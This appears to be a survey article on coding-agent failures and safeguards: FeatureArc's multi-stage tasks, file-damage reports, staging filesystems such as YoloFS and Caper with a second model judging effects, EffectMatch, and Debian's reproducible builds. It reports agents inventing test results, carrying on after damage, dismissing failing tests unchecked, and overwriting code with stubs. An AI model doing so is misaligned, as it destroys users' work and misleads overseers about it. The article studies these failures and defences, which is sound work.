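In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models add new features to software, which is harder than keeping a Python file intact. They searched the histories of 53 software projects for features that developers had built up over time, and turned 73 of them into tasks of 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the first stage adds a command, app.run(), that starts a job and returns its ID. The second adds app.runAndWait(), which calls app.run() and waits for the job to finish. The third lets the feature accept files. If the agent gets app.run() wrong, app.runAndWait() will call a faulty command.

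The agent receives the specification for one stage at a time and keeps the same session and workspace throughout. It can write and run any tests. After each stage, hidden tests check whether the new behaviour works and whether older behaviour still does, but the agent never receives the results and nobody repairs its code. A final set of hidden tests checks the whole feature. Of the ten agents tested, GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex and the other nine, including Claude Opus 5.5, ran in Claude Code.

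The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and delivered a working feature in 28.5%. For the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%. The tests are strict and the stages are large. The median stage changed 426 lines of code in the developers' own versions.

Agents rarely recovered from early failures. They passed the next stage's tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, 14 ended with a working feature. Testing only the newest work would also have missed failures, because a quarter of the runs that passed the final stage's tests (69 of 273) failed the tests for the whole feature.

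### Why the agents' own tests pass

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so agents can often fix their mistakes once they notice them.

In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run passed. Only 52.7% of those stages then passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests was almost worthless as evidence that the code would pass the hidden ones. Among the 713 stages that followed a failed stage and ended with the agent's tests passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

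Suppose the specification for the reporting service asks for a monthly total that leaves out refunded sales. The agent overlooks the part about refunds and adds up everything. Its test uses three ordinary sales, and the total is right. In the next stage, somebody asks for a comparison with the same month last year. The agent calls its own function for both totals and tests that it subtracts one from the other correctly. That test passes too. Neither test can reveal the error, because the first contains no refunds and the second checks only the subtraction. A person who had read the specification properly would have put a refund in the test data.

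Wang and colleagues isolated this problem in 239 stages. In each, the agent had no earlier failure to contend with, and its own tests touched on every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests for new behaviour failed. The cause was faulty logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of these stages, and a missed case or unfinished work in another 24.3%. An agent that misreads a requirement will usually write the same misreading into its test. The requirements weren't especially obscure. In a sample of 60 such stages, the specifications stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 and implied it in 12. In the other 14, the agent would have had to work it out from the existing code.

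The agents also rarely tested earlier stages, and a hidden failure did little to change how much they tested. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its tool calls for testing, both when the previous stage had failed and when it had not. This is unsurprising, since it had no indication of the failure.

Agents ended 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of these they dismissed the failure as unrelated to their work or older than it. They ran the same test on the code they started from to check this in only 23 of the 321, so they mostly didn't know whether they were right. Some of the dismissals may have been right, because 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests for new behaviour.

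Three language models read logs of the runs and judged what the agents had noticed. One of them, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the ten models tested. That isn't ideal, but a human reviewer who hadn't seen their answers agreed with the majority in 56 of 60 cases.

### Inherited damage or just more chances to fail?

A feature with several stages can fail more often than its first stage even if no error causes another, because it has more parts to get wrong. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, and when all earlier stages had passed, they passed the next one 70.1% of the time. Multiplying these rates predicts that 44% of two-stage features will work, and the actual figure was 44.4%. The drop from 62.7% to 28.5% therefore isn't good evidence of inherited damage. For a five-stage feature, the same multiplication gives 15%, but only 1.5% of runs on features with five or more stages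 succeeded. The longest features are probably harder in other ways too.

The gap between 70.2% and 22.6% is better evidence, but difficulty could explain some of it, since an agent is likely to fail twice on a hard feature. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents that faced the same stage of the same feature. The rates were 72.6% for agents that had passed the previous stage and 29.0% for those that had failed it, so the gap hardly shrank. However, stronger agents are more likely to be in the group that passed. The gap also appears for each agent separately, but that comparison is across different features. FeatureArc doesn't include a cleaner experiment that gives the same agent the same stage twice, once on top of its own faulty code and once on top of correct code.

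The most direct evidence comes from tracing individual failures to their causes. Earlier defects contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages and fully explained 47.1%, so nearly half of these failures would apparently not have happened if the agent had got the earlier work right. About a quarter were entirely new mistakes. The human reviewer agreed with the models' judgement of whether earlier defects were involved in all 90 cases checked.

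Some of these failures would be obvious in practice. In 18.1% of the stages that failed the tests for new behaviour, the tests couldn't compile, often because the agent had left out a function or given it the wrong form. Any program that relied on the missing function would fail just as quickly, and somebody would notice. The refund error is more worrying because the program keeps producing plausible totals.

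DELEGATE-52 offers less evidence that one error leads to another. If every round trip had done as much damage as the first, GPT-5.4 would have ended at 56%. It ended at 71.5%, with losses shrinking over the run, partly because of repetition. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single edit ten times, it kept about 87% of the content, compared with 67% when the edits varied, which suggests that much of the loss comes from new kinds of edit. Some errors did cause further damage. In the round trips with the worst scores, 8% of the instructions had become impossible to follow because earlier errors had destroyed the content they referred to. Mostly, though, errors accumulated because nobody removed them, and the model has no way to restore a figure like the hotel's 140.00 once it is gone from every file.

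FeatureArc's agents were better placed because they had received the earlier specifications in the same session and could have gone back to them. They were also fairly careful with working code. When every stage had passed its tests for new behaviour, the whole feature failed its own tests for new behaviour in only 7.3% of runs. This fits the Python result in DELEGATE-52. Coding agents now seem to do most of their lasting damage by getting new work wrong and then building on it, and much less by breaking old work.

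Real projects usually involve more feedback than either experiment allowed. In Tencent's records of 8,728 sessions with its coding assistant, users sent at least one further message in 43.5%. Some of those messages clarified what the user wanted, and others added a constraint or asked for more features. FeatureArc most resembles the case where someone hands over a whole feature and looks at it only when it is finished. A team that works this way could, after each stage, give the agent tests written by someone else, but writing those tests from the specification is a good part of the work the team hoped to avoid.

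### Round trips on real files

A company can use the round-trip check on its own documents if the edit can be reversed. Splitting, merging and converting between formats usually qualify. Adding a feature to a program doesn't, and neither does summarising a report, because nobody can recover the full report from the summary. Some edits qualify with a little preparation. For example, sorting a list destroys the original order, so the Microsoft researchers had the model save that order in a separate file.

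Laban told VentureBeat that a company needs a set of reversible edits typical of its work, a parser for its documents, and a function that compares the parsed versions. The parser may already exist, since the researchers adapted existing software for 30 of their 52 kinds of document. In the reporting service, an agent might convert requirements.txt to another manifest format. Converting it back and comparing its packages and versions with the original would show whether the agent had dropped a package or loosened an exact version.

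A perfect score doesn't prove that the agent made the requested change, so somebody still has to check the edit itself. If the agent puts the desk lamp in the travel file but leaves "Office" in its category column, merging the files still restores the original ledger exactly, and the check misses the mistake. A model that returns the document unchanged also gets full marks. The Microsoft researchers had GPT-5.4 check 12,409 edits for such failures. The models had at least partly followed the instruction in 94% of them, but in about one edit in six they had done only part of the job.

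A low score is also ambiguous, because the error may have occurred in the return step. It helps to use an ordinary script for that step where possible. A few lines of code can merge the ledger files, and if the script is correct, any difference comes from the agent's edit. For a ledger, it may be enough to count the entries and add up the amounts before and after. Checking for four entries and a total of 267.50 would have caught the wrong hotel bill, but it would miss two errors that cancel out.

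Since the large failures come suddenly, it makes sense to run the check after every edit, not just at the end of the job. The company should also keep a copy from before the agent's first edit and compare each version with it, allowing only for changes that somebody has approved since. If the check compares each version only with the one before, it can catch the wrong hotel bill only on the day it appears, because after that both copies contain 104.00.

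## Comparing files before and after an agent's command

Someone who asks an agent to edit a ledger knows which file to check afterwards. Knowing where to look is much harder when the agent runs an installer or a build script, because one command can change files all over the machine. One remedy is to record the state of the files before each command and list what changed afterwards. Several research teams built tools for this in 2026. The tools are good at exposing changes that look out of place, but somebody still has to recognise when a plausible change is wrong.

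### The damage people report

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 public reports of agents misusing files, also sorted the harm by type in the 207 reports that contained either confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting was the most common type, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. Some agents replaced working source code with placeholder stubs, and others replaced real data with generated data. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached files outside the project, which the project's diff doesn't cover.

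Among the reports that said whether files were recovered, 40% of users couldn't fully recover them, and another 29% did so only with considerable effort. The agents' own accounts were of little help, since 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and another 11% gave a false account, for example by inventing test results.

People chose to publish these reports, so the percentages describe complaints, not agents' mistakes in general. About 70% of the reports came from GitHub issues, the pages where users report problems with a program. A user who restores a file with one command has little reason to open an issue, so the 40% is probably too high. The 68% is probably too high as well, since a user has nothing to complain about if the agent notices and repairs its mistake. The 10% of users who noticed the harm late is probably too low. Overwriting may also be more common relative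 to deletion than it is in the reports, because a missing file tends to cause an error at once, while a file with the wrong contents may still load.

Developers can already use Git to record versions of a project's files and compare them. But Git doesn't track files outside the project or files it has been set to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. It also stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Claude Code has its own rewind function, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it restores only files that Claude edited directly, not those changed by shell commands.

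### Holding changes back until someone accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that covers every file an agent can reach. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. If the command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent finds the new version in the usual place, so its next command works normally.
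2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed, deleted or renamed.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in case the user wants to inspect them.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the combined changes and accepts or rejects them. Only accepted changes reach the real files, and the agent can't accept its own.

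Holding changes apart from the real files like this is called *staging*.

To test YoloFS, the researchers prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command had a destructive side effect. In one, for example, the code formatter also deleted documentation. They asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to run each command, without hinting that it should look for damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8. In one of those 8, a tool that should only have checked the code deleted two files, and the agent remarked that this "seems unusual for a linting tool".

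In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One installer had replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and the agent judged the result "safe and expected for a dependency installation". YoloFS still kept the changes staged, so a user could have rejected them.

These three cases most resemble latent damage. Almost anyone would wonder why a formatter had deleted documentation, but an installer is expected to add new settings. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. A real installation can create thousands of files, and the changed settings would be one entry among them.

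The researchers also gave the agent 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file, to test whether YoloFS hindered it. Claude Code succeeded at 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. But the interruption counts exclude the review at the end of a session, where YoloFS puts most of the user's work.

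In tests of another system, *Planarian* (2026), frequent snapshots added only about 1% to the running time of system administration tasks and less than 3% to that of build tasks.

Staging also allows an automatic check before changes reach the real files. The system in *Aegis OS* (2026) can merge other agents' changes into the staged copy and then compile it. If one agent has renamed a function and another still calls it by the old name, the compiler reports an error and the real files stay unchanged. Such a check misses any damage that doesn't make it fail. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) describes two agents that work in parallel and both write to the same test file. One agent's version replaces the other's, so one agent's tests run with the wrong setup but still pass.

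### Letting a second model judge the effects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the YoloFS test to 102 dangerous tasks. In each, a tool does its normal job but also deletes a file or replaces its contents with a stub. The agent used a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and without safeguards 71.6% of its runs ended in damage. YoloFS cut this to 35.3%. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 YoloFS runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in damage. The researchers seem to have counted damage that was still staged, so a careful user might have rejected some of it.

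The paper's own system, Caper, uses a second model to decide whether to accept a command's effects. Caper runs each shell command in an isolated container with no network access and records what the command does. The second model receives the user's request and a short report of the effects, including the changed lines of small text files. If it rejects the effects, Caper restores the container and sends the agent the reason. With Caper, damage fell to 7.8% of tasks. The agent also completed 60.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 22.5% under YoloFS, perhaps because it could use that feedback on its next attempt.

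A system could reach a low damage rate by blocking nearly everything, so the researchers gave each dangerous task a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also varied what the second model received:

| Information given to the second model | Dangerous tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
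| The same, plus observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| The same, plus observed effects with the changed lines | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A model that reads only the command can prevent a lot of damage, but it does so by treating every command as suspect. Seeing the command's effects lets it distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. Seeing the changed lines also helps, especially when the tool is a hard-to-read compiled program. For those tools, withholding the changed lines from the model raised the damage rate from 4.2% to 20.8%. In one task, a deployment tool modified src/app.js, which a deployment might have a good reason to do, but the changed lines showed that the tool had replaced the code with a comment.

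The second model has to be good enough to use the report. When the researchers substituted a weaker one, 33.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage even though the model was given the observed effects.

A change in a file's size can also be a clue. In another task, a database migration tool dropped three tables, and the database shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB. The second model blocked the command because of the shrinkage, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the part that performed the migration. Catching the damage was partly luck, because the tool had also compacted the database. Without that step, the file would probably have stayed the same size.

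It is unclear how well Caper would work against latent damage. The tools in these tasks deleted whole files or replaced them with stubs, which is much more obvious than swapping two digits or loosening a version number. Caper also checks only shell commands and leaves the harness to handle an agent's direct edits, which could introduce fault B or C.

### The log that vanished

*From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to recover missing records from an SQLite database. SQLite keeps a whole database in one main file and often writes recent changes to a separate log first. The main file was 8,192 bytes, and the 16,512-byte log held the only copy of six missing records.

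At step 2, the agent opened the database to read it. The command succeeded without an error, but the log disappeared. At step 9, the agent tried to back up the log, which was already gone. It later rebuilt the log, then erased it again at step 38 by reading the database the same way. It worked out the cause only at step 95, and then ran out of time.

SQLite was doing its normal cleanup. According to SQLite's documentation, usually only the main file remains once no program has the database open. Deleting the log is normally harmless, because SQLite first copies the log's contents into the main file. However, it skips entries that fail an integrity check and doesn't report an error. The log in this task was presumably damaged, so SQLite deleted it without saving the records.

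A test run after step 2 might well have passed, since the database still opened and answered queries. A before-and-after comparison would have listed main.db-wal as deleted, even though the command was only supposed to read. That would have given the agent a reason to stop at step 2 instead of step 95, and a snapshot would have let it restore the log.

### Changes that nobody requested

The log's deletion would have been easy to spot because the list of changes was so short. Agents often make longer lists by leaving things behind. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, compared software projects before and after agents worked on them and counted changes that the task didn't call for. They tested ten combinations of agent and model, all with models from 2025. The first figure in each cell below is for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the figure in brackets is the highest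 for any combination:

| Unrequested change | Writing a function | Adding, moving or deleting files | Running or testing a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a new file | 4.7% (10.3%) | 2.0% (6.5%) | 79.0% (79.0%) |
| Changed an existing file | 1.0% (3.2%) | 8.0% (21.5%) | 8.5% (30.0%) |
| Deleted a file | 0% (0.5%) | 12.0% (24.0%) | 0% (3.5%) |
| Changed the environment | 9.8% (10.0%) | 11.0% (15.5%) | 28.0% (53.0%) |

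The 79% reflects test scripts and drafts that the agent didn't clean up. These do little harm by themselves, but a reviewer who finds leftover scripts in four out of five runs may stop looking closely at new files. The deletions are more serious, although some of the tasks asked the agent to find and remove a misplaced file, so a wrong guess counted as an unrequested deletion. Newer models may have lower rates on all of these.

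Environment changes, such as installing a package, often leave no trace in the project's files. To find them, Do and colleagues had a model read the log of each run. On a sample of 200 runs, its judgements about environment changes matched those of human reviewers 92.5% of the time. Fault A in the reporting service starts with an environment change.

### Faults A, B and C in a diff

Fault B is visible in the manifest's diff:

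```
- pandas==2.3.3
+ pandas>=2.3
```

To object to this, a reviewer has to know that pandas 3 exists and that it changes how this program behaves. Otherwise the new line looks fine, since many projects specify version ranges on purpose. The deleted lockfile is a better warning sign, because an agent that only needed to add an Excel report had no obvious reason to remove it.

With fault C, the diff contains a new line that gives an exact version number for the web library. This looks like good practice, so a reviewer has little reason to look up the version.

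Fault A is a missing line in requirements.txt, which doesn't appear in the diff because the agent never touched it. The new function uses pandas to write an Excel file, but its code doesn't mention openpyxl, so the reviewer would have to remember that pandas needs openpyxl for this. Connecting two files is hard even when both are in the diff. In the survey reported in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), 28.5% of code reviewers described difficulty with dependencies between files, and 37.7% had trouble judging the overall effect of a change that spans several files.

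Comparing files across the whole machine works better. When the agent installs openpyxl, dozens of new files appear in the folder where Python keeps its packages, while requirements.txt stays the same. This mismatch is visible without reading the new files. A script could list the installed packages before and after the session and flag any new one that is neither in requirements.txt nor a dependency of a package listed there. The script would still miss openpyxl if it was left over from an earlier task, since it would be in both lists. Running the code in a clean environment would catch the missing requirement in either case.

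Lockfile diffs pose a different problem because they contain too much. Gamage and colleagues interviewed five JavaScript developers about npm and pnpm, and all five found lockfiles too long and hard to read. One Python developer called the diffs annoying to review and got little value from them, and another was much more likely to review the manifest than the lockfile. None of the developers in the study paid attention to the digests.

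Reviewers have understandable reasons to skip the lockfile. Adding pandas puts one line in the manifest but several entries in the lockfile, and nobody can tell whether a digest is right by looking at it. But a reviewer who reads only the manifest never sees the versions of the indirect dependencies.

A program could shorten the job by parsing the old and new lockfiles and listing only the packages added, removed or moved to another version. The Microsoft researchers took the same approach with their parsers for ledgers. For fault B, the summary could be "pandas: fixed at 2.3.3 before, no fixed version now". This would make the change easy to see, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether it is acceptable.

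### Reading back databases and online records

Comparing files works poorly for databases, because ordinary use constantly changes a database file and the file is often on another company's machine. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares records instead. In its main example, an agent has permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database also has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, which adds a notification that nobody approved. The database reports success, and if the agent reads the invoice back, it finds the status "paid". The notification is in another table, so the agent has no reason to suspect anything.

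The EffectMatch system starts from a list of permitted changes supplied by the application, not the agent. It runs the agent's command inside a transaction, which lets the database make provisional changes that it can still cancel. While the transaction is open, EffectMatch records every write to the tables it covers, including writes by triggers. It saves the changes only if they match the list.

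The researchers first tried this on three database tasks, where they introduced extra writes, missing rows and altered values. Ordinary execution saved all 27 faulty results, while EffectMatch saved none. Both saved all nine correct results.

A larger test on 206 shopping, customer support and travel tasks showed that error messages are a poor guide to whether the stored data is right. The test included a simpler safeguard, which discarded an agent's changes whenever a tool reported an error. When the researchers duplicated one of the writes, this safeguard saved a wrong result in 138 of 618 runs, the same number as with no safeguard. It also discarded 21 of 618 correct results because the agent had hit an error and recovered. EffectMatch did not save any wrong results or discard any correct ones.

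EffectMatch's main limitation is that someone has to know the right result in advance. This is realistic for an invoice, where business rules determine what should change. It isn't realistic for most programming work, because if someone could list every line the monthly report needs, there would be little left for the agent to do. The 206-task test used the saved result of a correct run as the answer key, which real users wouldn't have.

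Online services usually don't let a program inspect a change and cancel it before it takes effect. For GitHub, EffectMatch therefore sends the change, fetches the issue again, and compares its title, text, status, labels and assignees with the approved values. In 40 runs, the researchers altered the title without the agent's knowledge. EffectMatch detected the mismatch every time and stopped the steps that depended on the change, but the wrong title stayed on GitHub.

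### What a snapshot can't restore

Staging works because the filesystem sits between the agent and the disk and can withhold a change from everyone else, but an outside service usually acts on a request as soon as it arrives. Suppose the agent publishes a faulty version of the reporting service. A branch office may install it within minutes, and restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't affect that copy. As Mraz and colleagues point out, undoing such an effect takes a compensating action, a new action that counteracts the first. Here the company could publish a corrected version, but the branch office would still have run the faulty one.

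The rewind tool in *AgentRewind* (2026) has the same limit. It does not undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes inside other running programs.

Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS on a second benchmark, SABER, which includes tasks where an agent can leak credentials. YoloFS didn't reduce harm there. With it, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no safeguard, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to credentials that had already left the machine.

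The other option is to hold back a message before the agent sends it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps outgoing messages and calls in an outbox until it has checked the task as a whole. The system prevented the forbidden effect in all 45 test workflows, each of which had produced one under ordinary execution. An outbox suits a chat message or a deployment notice because the agent can continue without a reply. It is less useful when the agent needs the reply, such as when it requests exchange rates from a website.

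Even local changes can be awkward to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested a case where an agent commits a change to Git and a colleague then commits another. The usual command for undoing the latest commit removes the colleague's commit from the history and leaves the agent's in place. In a database test, the tool had already saved an update by the time it returned, so a later command to cancel the transaction did not undo the update. Each scenario had only two trials, but these tools behave predictably enough that more would probably give the same results.

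Restoring a complete snapshot avoids some of these problems, but it also erases valid work done since the snapshot, and more of that work is lost the later someone discovers the damage. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested 300 cases in which a change to be undone was followed by a valid change to be kept. Restoring the full snapshot failed in all of them because it erased both changes. If a branch office reports wrong sales figures a month after fault B, the company won't want to lose a month of work to recover the old manifest. Old snapshots are more useful for tracing the fault. A developer can compare them in sequence to find the command that loosened the pandas requirement, restore that line and the lockfile, and then work out which of the month's summaries were wrong.

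## Debian's rule that packages must rebuild identically

In fault D, the reporting service's source is correct, but the published file has a tax rate of zero because the release build reused a contaminated module. Rebuilding from source on another machine could reveal this, but only if correct builds always give the same bytes. A lot of software needs fixes before its builds are this consistent.

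Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, has been making those repairs since 2013. Its maintainers upload source code, its servers build about 42,000 source packages, and users install the results. A new version of a package usually enters a branch called unstable and then migrates to testing, the branch that becomes the next stable release. In *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, Borisov expects that release, Debian 14 or "forky", in mid-2027.

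Since 9 May 2026, Debian's migration software has kept new packages out of the testing distribution if Debian can't rebuild them identically. It also blocks updates to packages that used to rebuild identically and no longer do. Debian announced the change in *bits from the release team*.

### From the build record to the blocked package

The check works as follows:

1. When a Debian server builds a package, it also writes a .buildinfo file, which records the build environment, including the exact versions of the compiler and other tools.
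2. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, takes the published package and its .buildinfo file. It sets up a fresh, minimal Debian system with the recorded versions and runs the build again.
3. The service compares the new package with the published one. If the digests are the same, the package counts as reproduced. If they differ, a tool called diffoscope unpacks both and shows where.
4. The migration software reads the result and blocks the package if it is new or has got worse.

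Step 2 depends on the record from step 1, and many packages on npm and PyPI come without one.

The rule is looser than the announcement suggests. Packages that were already in testing and have never reproduced can stay there for now. Gevers (2026) of the release team explained in a follow-up message that a maintainer who can't fix a problem can request an exception by filing a bug report. The team can also exempt a whole category of packages or ignore the results for one type of processor. The comparison leaves out the separate packages that hold debugging information.

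Levsen (2026), a developer who has worked on reproducible builds since 2014, reports in the talk *reproduce.debian.net* that 97.2% of packages in forky rebuild identically on amd64, the processor type in most PCs and servers. The share was 98.3% for packages that are the same on every processor, which include most pure Python ones, and about 91% on two less common processor types. One of those, riscv64, had fewer failed sources than amd64 (338 and 512), so its lower share probably reflects packages still waiting for a rebuild. Security updates for the current stable release, which the new rule doesn't cover, were at 82.7% on amd64, though only 15 sources failed.

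Debian's first mass rebuild, in September 2013, reproduced 24% of packages, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). In June 2026, the developer kpcyrd noted in *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* (2026) that every package in a basic container image of Debian's unstable branch had been reproduced. Levsen still expects a fully reproducible release to take "a few more years", according to *bits from the release team (Debian)* (2026).

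Reports on Debian sometimes give a lower figure of about 95%, which comes from a different test. Reproducible Builds, a project that grew out of Debian's work, builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. It lists 95.4% of forky's packages on amd64 as passing, 3.3% as giving different bytes and 0.9% as failing to build. This test is good at finding fragile builds, but it doesn't examine the file that users install. If an attacker controlled Debian's build server, both test builds could be clean and identical while the published package contained a backdoor. Reproducible Builds (2026) explained in its May report that only rebuilding the published files can show whether the build system is compromised.

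### Why the same source can give different bytes

A build picks up many facts about the moment and the machine, and some of them end up in the artifact.

| Cause | How it changes the artifact | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the build time into the program, its manual or the archive | Use the date of the last source change |
| Time zone | The same moment becomes a different date or hour | Set one time zone for every build |
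| Build path | The compiler records the folder that holds the source | Build in the same folder, or remove the path |
| File order | The archive lists files in the order the disk returns them | Sort the names first |
| Parallel work | Several jobs run at once, and a tool joins their results in order of completion | Sort the results before joining them |
| Operating system | The build records the version of the running kernel | Leave it out |

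Timestamps are the most common reason that packages don't rebuild identically. Levsen's slide of causes lists them six times, build paths twice, and then "all the rest". Developers are still finding timestamps in unexpected places. In July 2026, Reproducible Builds (2026) added two examples, a build date from towncrier (a Python tool that writes release notes) and a font editor whose output varies with the time zone.

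The standard remedy is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Tools that support it use this date instead of the clock. Debian sets it automatically to the date of the latest entry in the package's changelog, and a project in Git can use the date of its last commit. Setting the machine's clock to a fixed time before each build wouldn't be enough. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* points out that a long build varies in length from run to run, so a tool that runs near the end would still record a different time.

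Some tools ignore the setting. Developers can then remove the dates from the finished file, or run the tool with libfaketime, a library that intercepts requests for the time and returns a fixed time. The fixed time can cause problems if part of the build measures elapsed time. According to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*, using libfaketime with parallel compilation made builds of Tor Browser differ.

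File order is easier to fix, but sorted files can still come out in a different order on different machines, because the order of capital and small letters depends on the machine's language settings. The command in Reproducible Builds' *Stable order for inputs* therefore also fixes the language setting used for sorting. To find packages affected by file order, the project built disorderfs, a filesystem that can return files in a deliberately unusual order.

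Build paths can differ in form as well as in location. Reproducible Builds' *Variations in the build environment* describes two builds that produced different files because one used a full path and the other a relative one. If the .buildinfo file records the build folder, a rebuilder can use the same one.

### One date in a small file

Suppose the reporting service's build produces a file containing only the tax rate and the build date. A real digest is too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one. The toy digest is the sum of the file's first digit times 1, its second digit times 2 and so on.

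| Build | Contents | Toy digest |
|---|---|---|
| Company's build on 9 May | rate 20, built 2026-05-09 | 184 |
| Rebuild on 10 May | rate 20, built 2026-05-10 | 103 |

The tax rate is right both times, but the digests don't match. The fix is to change one line of the build script:

```python
# before
built = time.time()

# after
built = int(os.environ.get("SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH", time.time()))
```

If the source last changed on 1 May 2026, both builders set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to 1777593600, which is midnight on that day in universal time. The day of the build no longer matters:

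| Build with the fixed date | Contents | Toy digest |
|---|---|---|
| Company's build on 9 May | rate 20, built 2026-05-01 | 104 |
| Rebuild on 10 May | rate 20, built 2026-05-01 | 104 |
| Company's build with the contaminated cache | rate 00, built 2026-05-01 | 102 |

The last row is fault D. Before the fix, every rebuild on a later day gave a different digest, so nobody would have had a reason to look into one more mismatch. Now a mismatch means something. (The toy digest would be useless against an attacker, who could easily find a different file that also adds up to 104. With a modern digest such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to do that.)

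A mismatch can take a lot of work to investigate even when the cause is trivial. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* gives the example of someone who investigates two different programs and finds that they differ only in a timestamp or the name of the user who ran the build. Much of the effort to remove harmless differences is therefore meant to make harmful ones visible.

### What a match proves

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate identical copies of the artifacts. So if a rebuild matches, the published artifact follows from the declared source, tools and instructions, and nobody added anything to it between the source and the download, unless the rebuild was altered in the same way.

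A match doesn't mean that the source is correct, the tools are trustworthy or the program works. It is also no evidence about files that nobody has rebuilt. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* distinguishes a reproducible build from a *verified* reproducible build, whose result somebody has independently recreated. A company that describes its releases as reproducible may have removed all the dates and sorted all the files without anyone having rebuilt last week's release to check it.

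### The four faults under Debian's check

Debian's method would catch fault D. The rebuilder starts with a fresh system, generates the module from the real tax table, and gets a file with the right rate and a different digest from the released one. The method fails if the rebuilder uses the same cache as the release build, because it would then fetch the module with the zero rate and report a match. A company that sets up a second build server to check the first would have to keep their caches separate.

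The tax table complicates this case because it is in a folder that several projects share, so an outsider with only the service's own source couldn't build the service. The company would first have to declare the table as a build input, and anyone who did that would probably notice that the cache key leaves it out.

Fault C always passes, because an untampered rebuild uses the same vulnerable web library. Levsen points out that software can build reproducibly and still be insecure.

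Fault A will usually pass as well. Building a Python package mostly means copying the source files into an archive and adding a description, so the build doesn't run the Excel export or look for openpyxl. In a compiled language, a missing library often stops the build, as in Vangala and Malik's C++ projects. Levsen reports that Debian's constant rebuilding also finds many packages that no longer build. For problems that appear only when the program runs, Debian has separate checks, called autopkgtests, that install and test the finished package. Failing them can also block a migration, but like other clean-environment runs, they cover only the functions that somebody thought to test.

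Fault B is harder to classify because whether a rebuild reveals it depends on when the rebuild happens and what the artifact contains. In a rebuild today, the package manager installs the same version of pandas as it did for the release, so the files match. In a rebuild next year, it might install pandas 3. If the company bundles pandas into the program it ships, the new file will then be very different and its digest will change. If the artifact only has a line requiring pandas 2.3 or later, that line will stay the same, so the rebuild will match even though a new installation gives wrong totals. Debian's method is especially unlikely to reveal fault B because the rebuilder installs the versions listed in the .buildinfo file instead of selecting them again.

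A package can pass a rebuild early and fail one later, as happened in a case from the Reproducible Builds mailing list, described in the project's May report. A public service listed the Arch Linux package of grep, a text search tool, as reproduced, but a user called cen rebuilt it and got different bytes. The build fetched translations from a remote server, and these had changed in the meantime. The user suggested rebuilding packages that have already passed, at increasing intervals. A company worried about fault B could add this with little effort, as long as the later rebuilds choose their dependencies afresh.

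### Rebuilding old releases in F-Droid and Nix

Late rebuilds also fail for reasons unrelated to a fault. F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android apps, builds apps from source and since 2018 has tested whether they reproduce. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once passed this test. They succeeded with 15,831, or 83.7%, and 94% of those were still identical to the published file. Roughly one in five versions that had once passed would therefore fail now.

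Dependencies that were no longer available caused 76% of the failed builds, and missing source code caused another 10%. F-Droid also keeps no explicit record of which Debian version it used to build each app, so the researchers had to infer it from the publication date. They put in more effort than most users would, so a typical user trying to build an old app would probably fail more often.

Some of the mismatches look a lot like fault B. When the researchers rebuilt a version of Joplin, a note-taking app, the result contained extra code, probably because the build used a different version of the zip-file library zip4j. Android apps include their libraries, so the change was visible in the built app.

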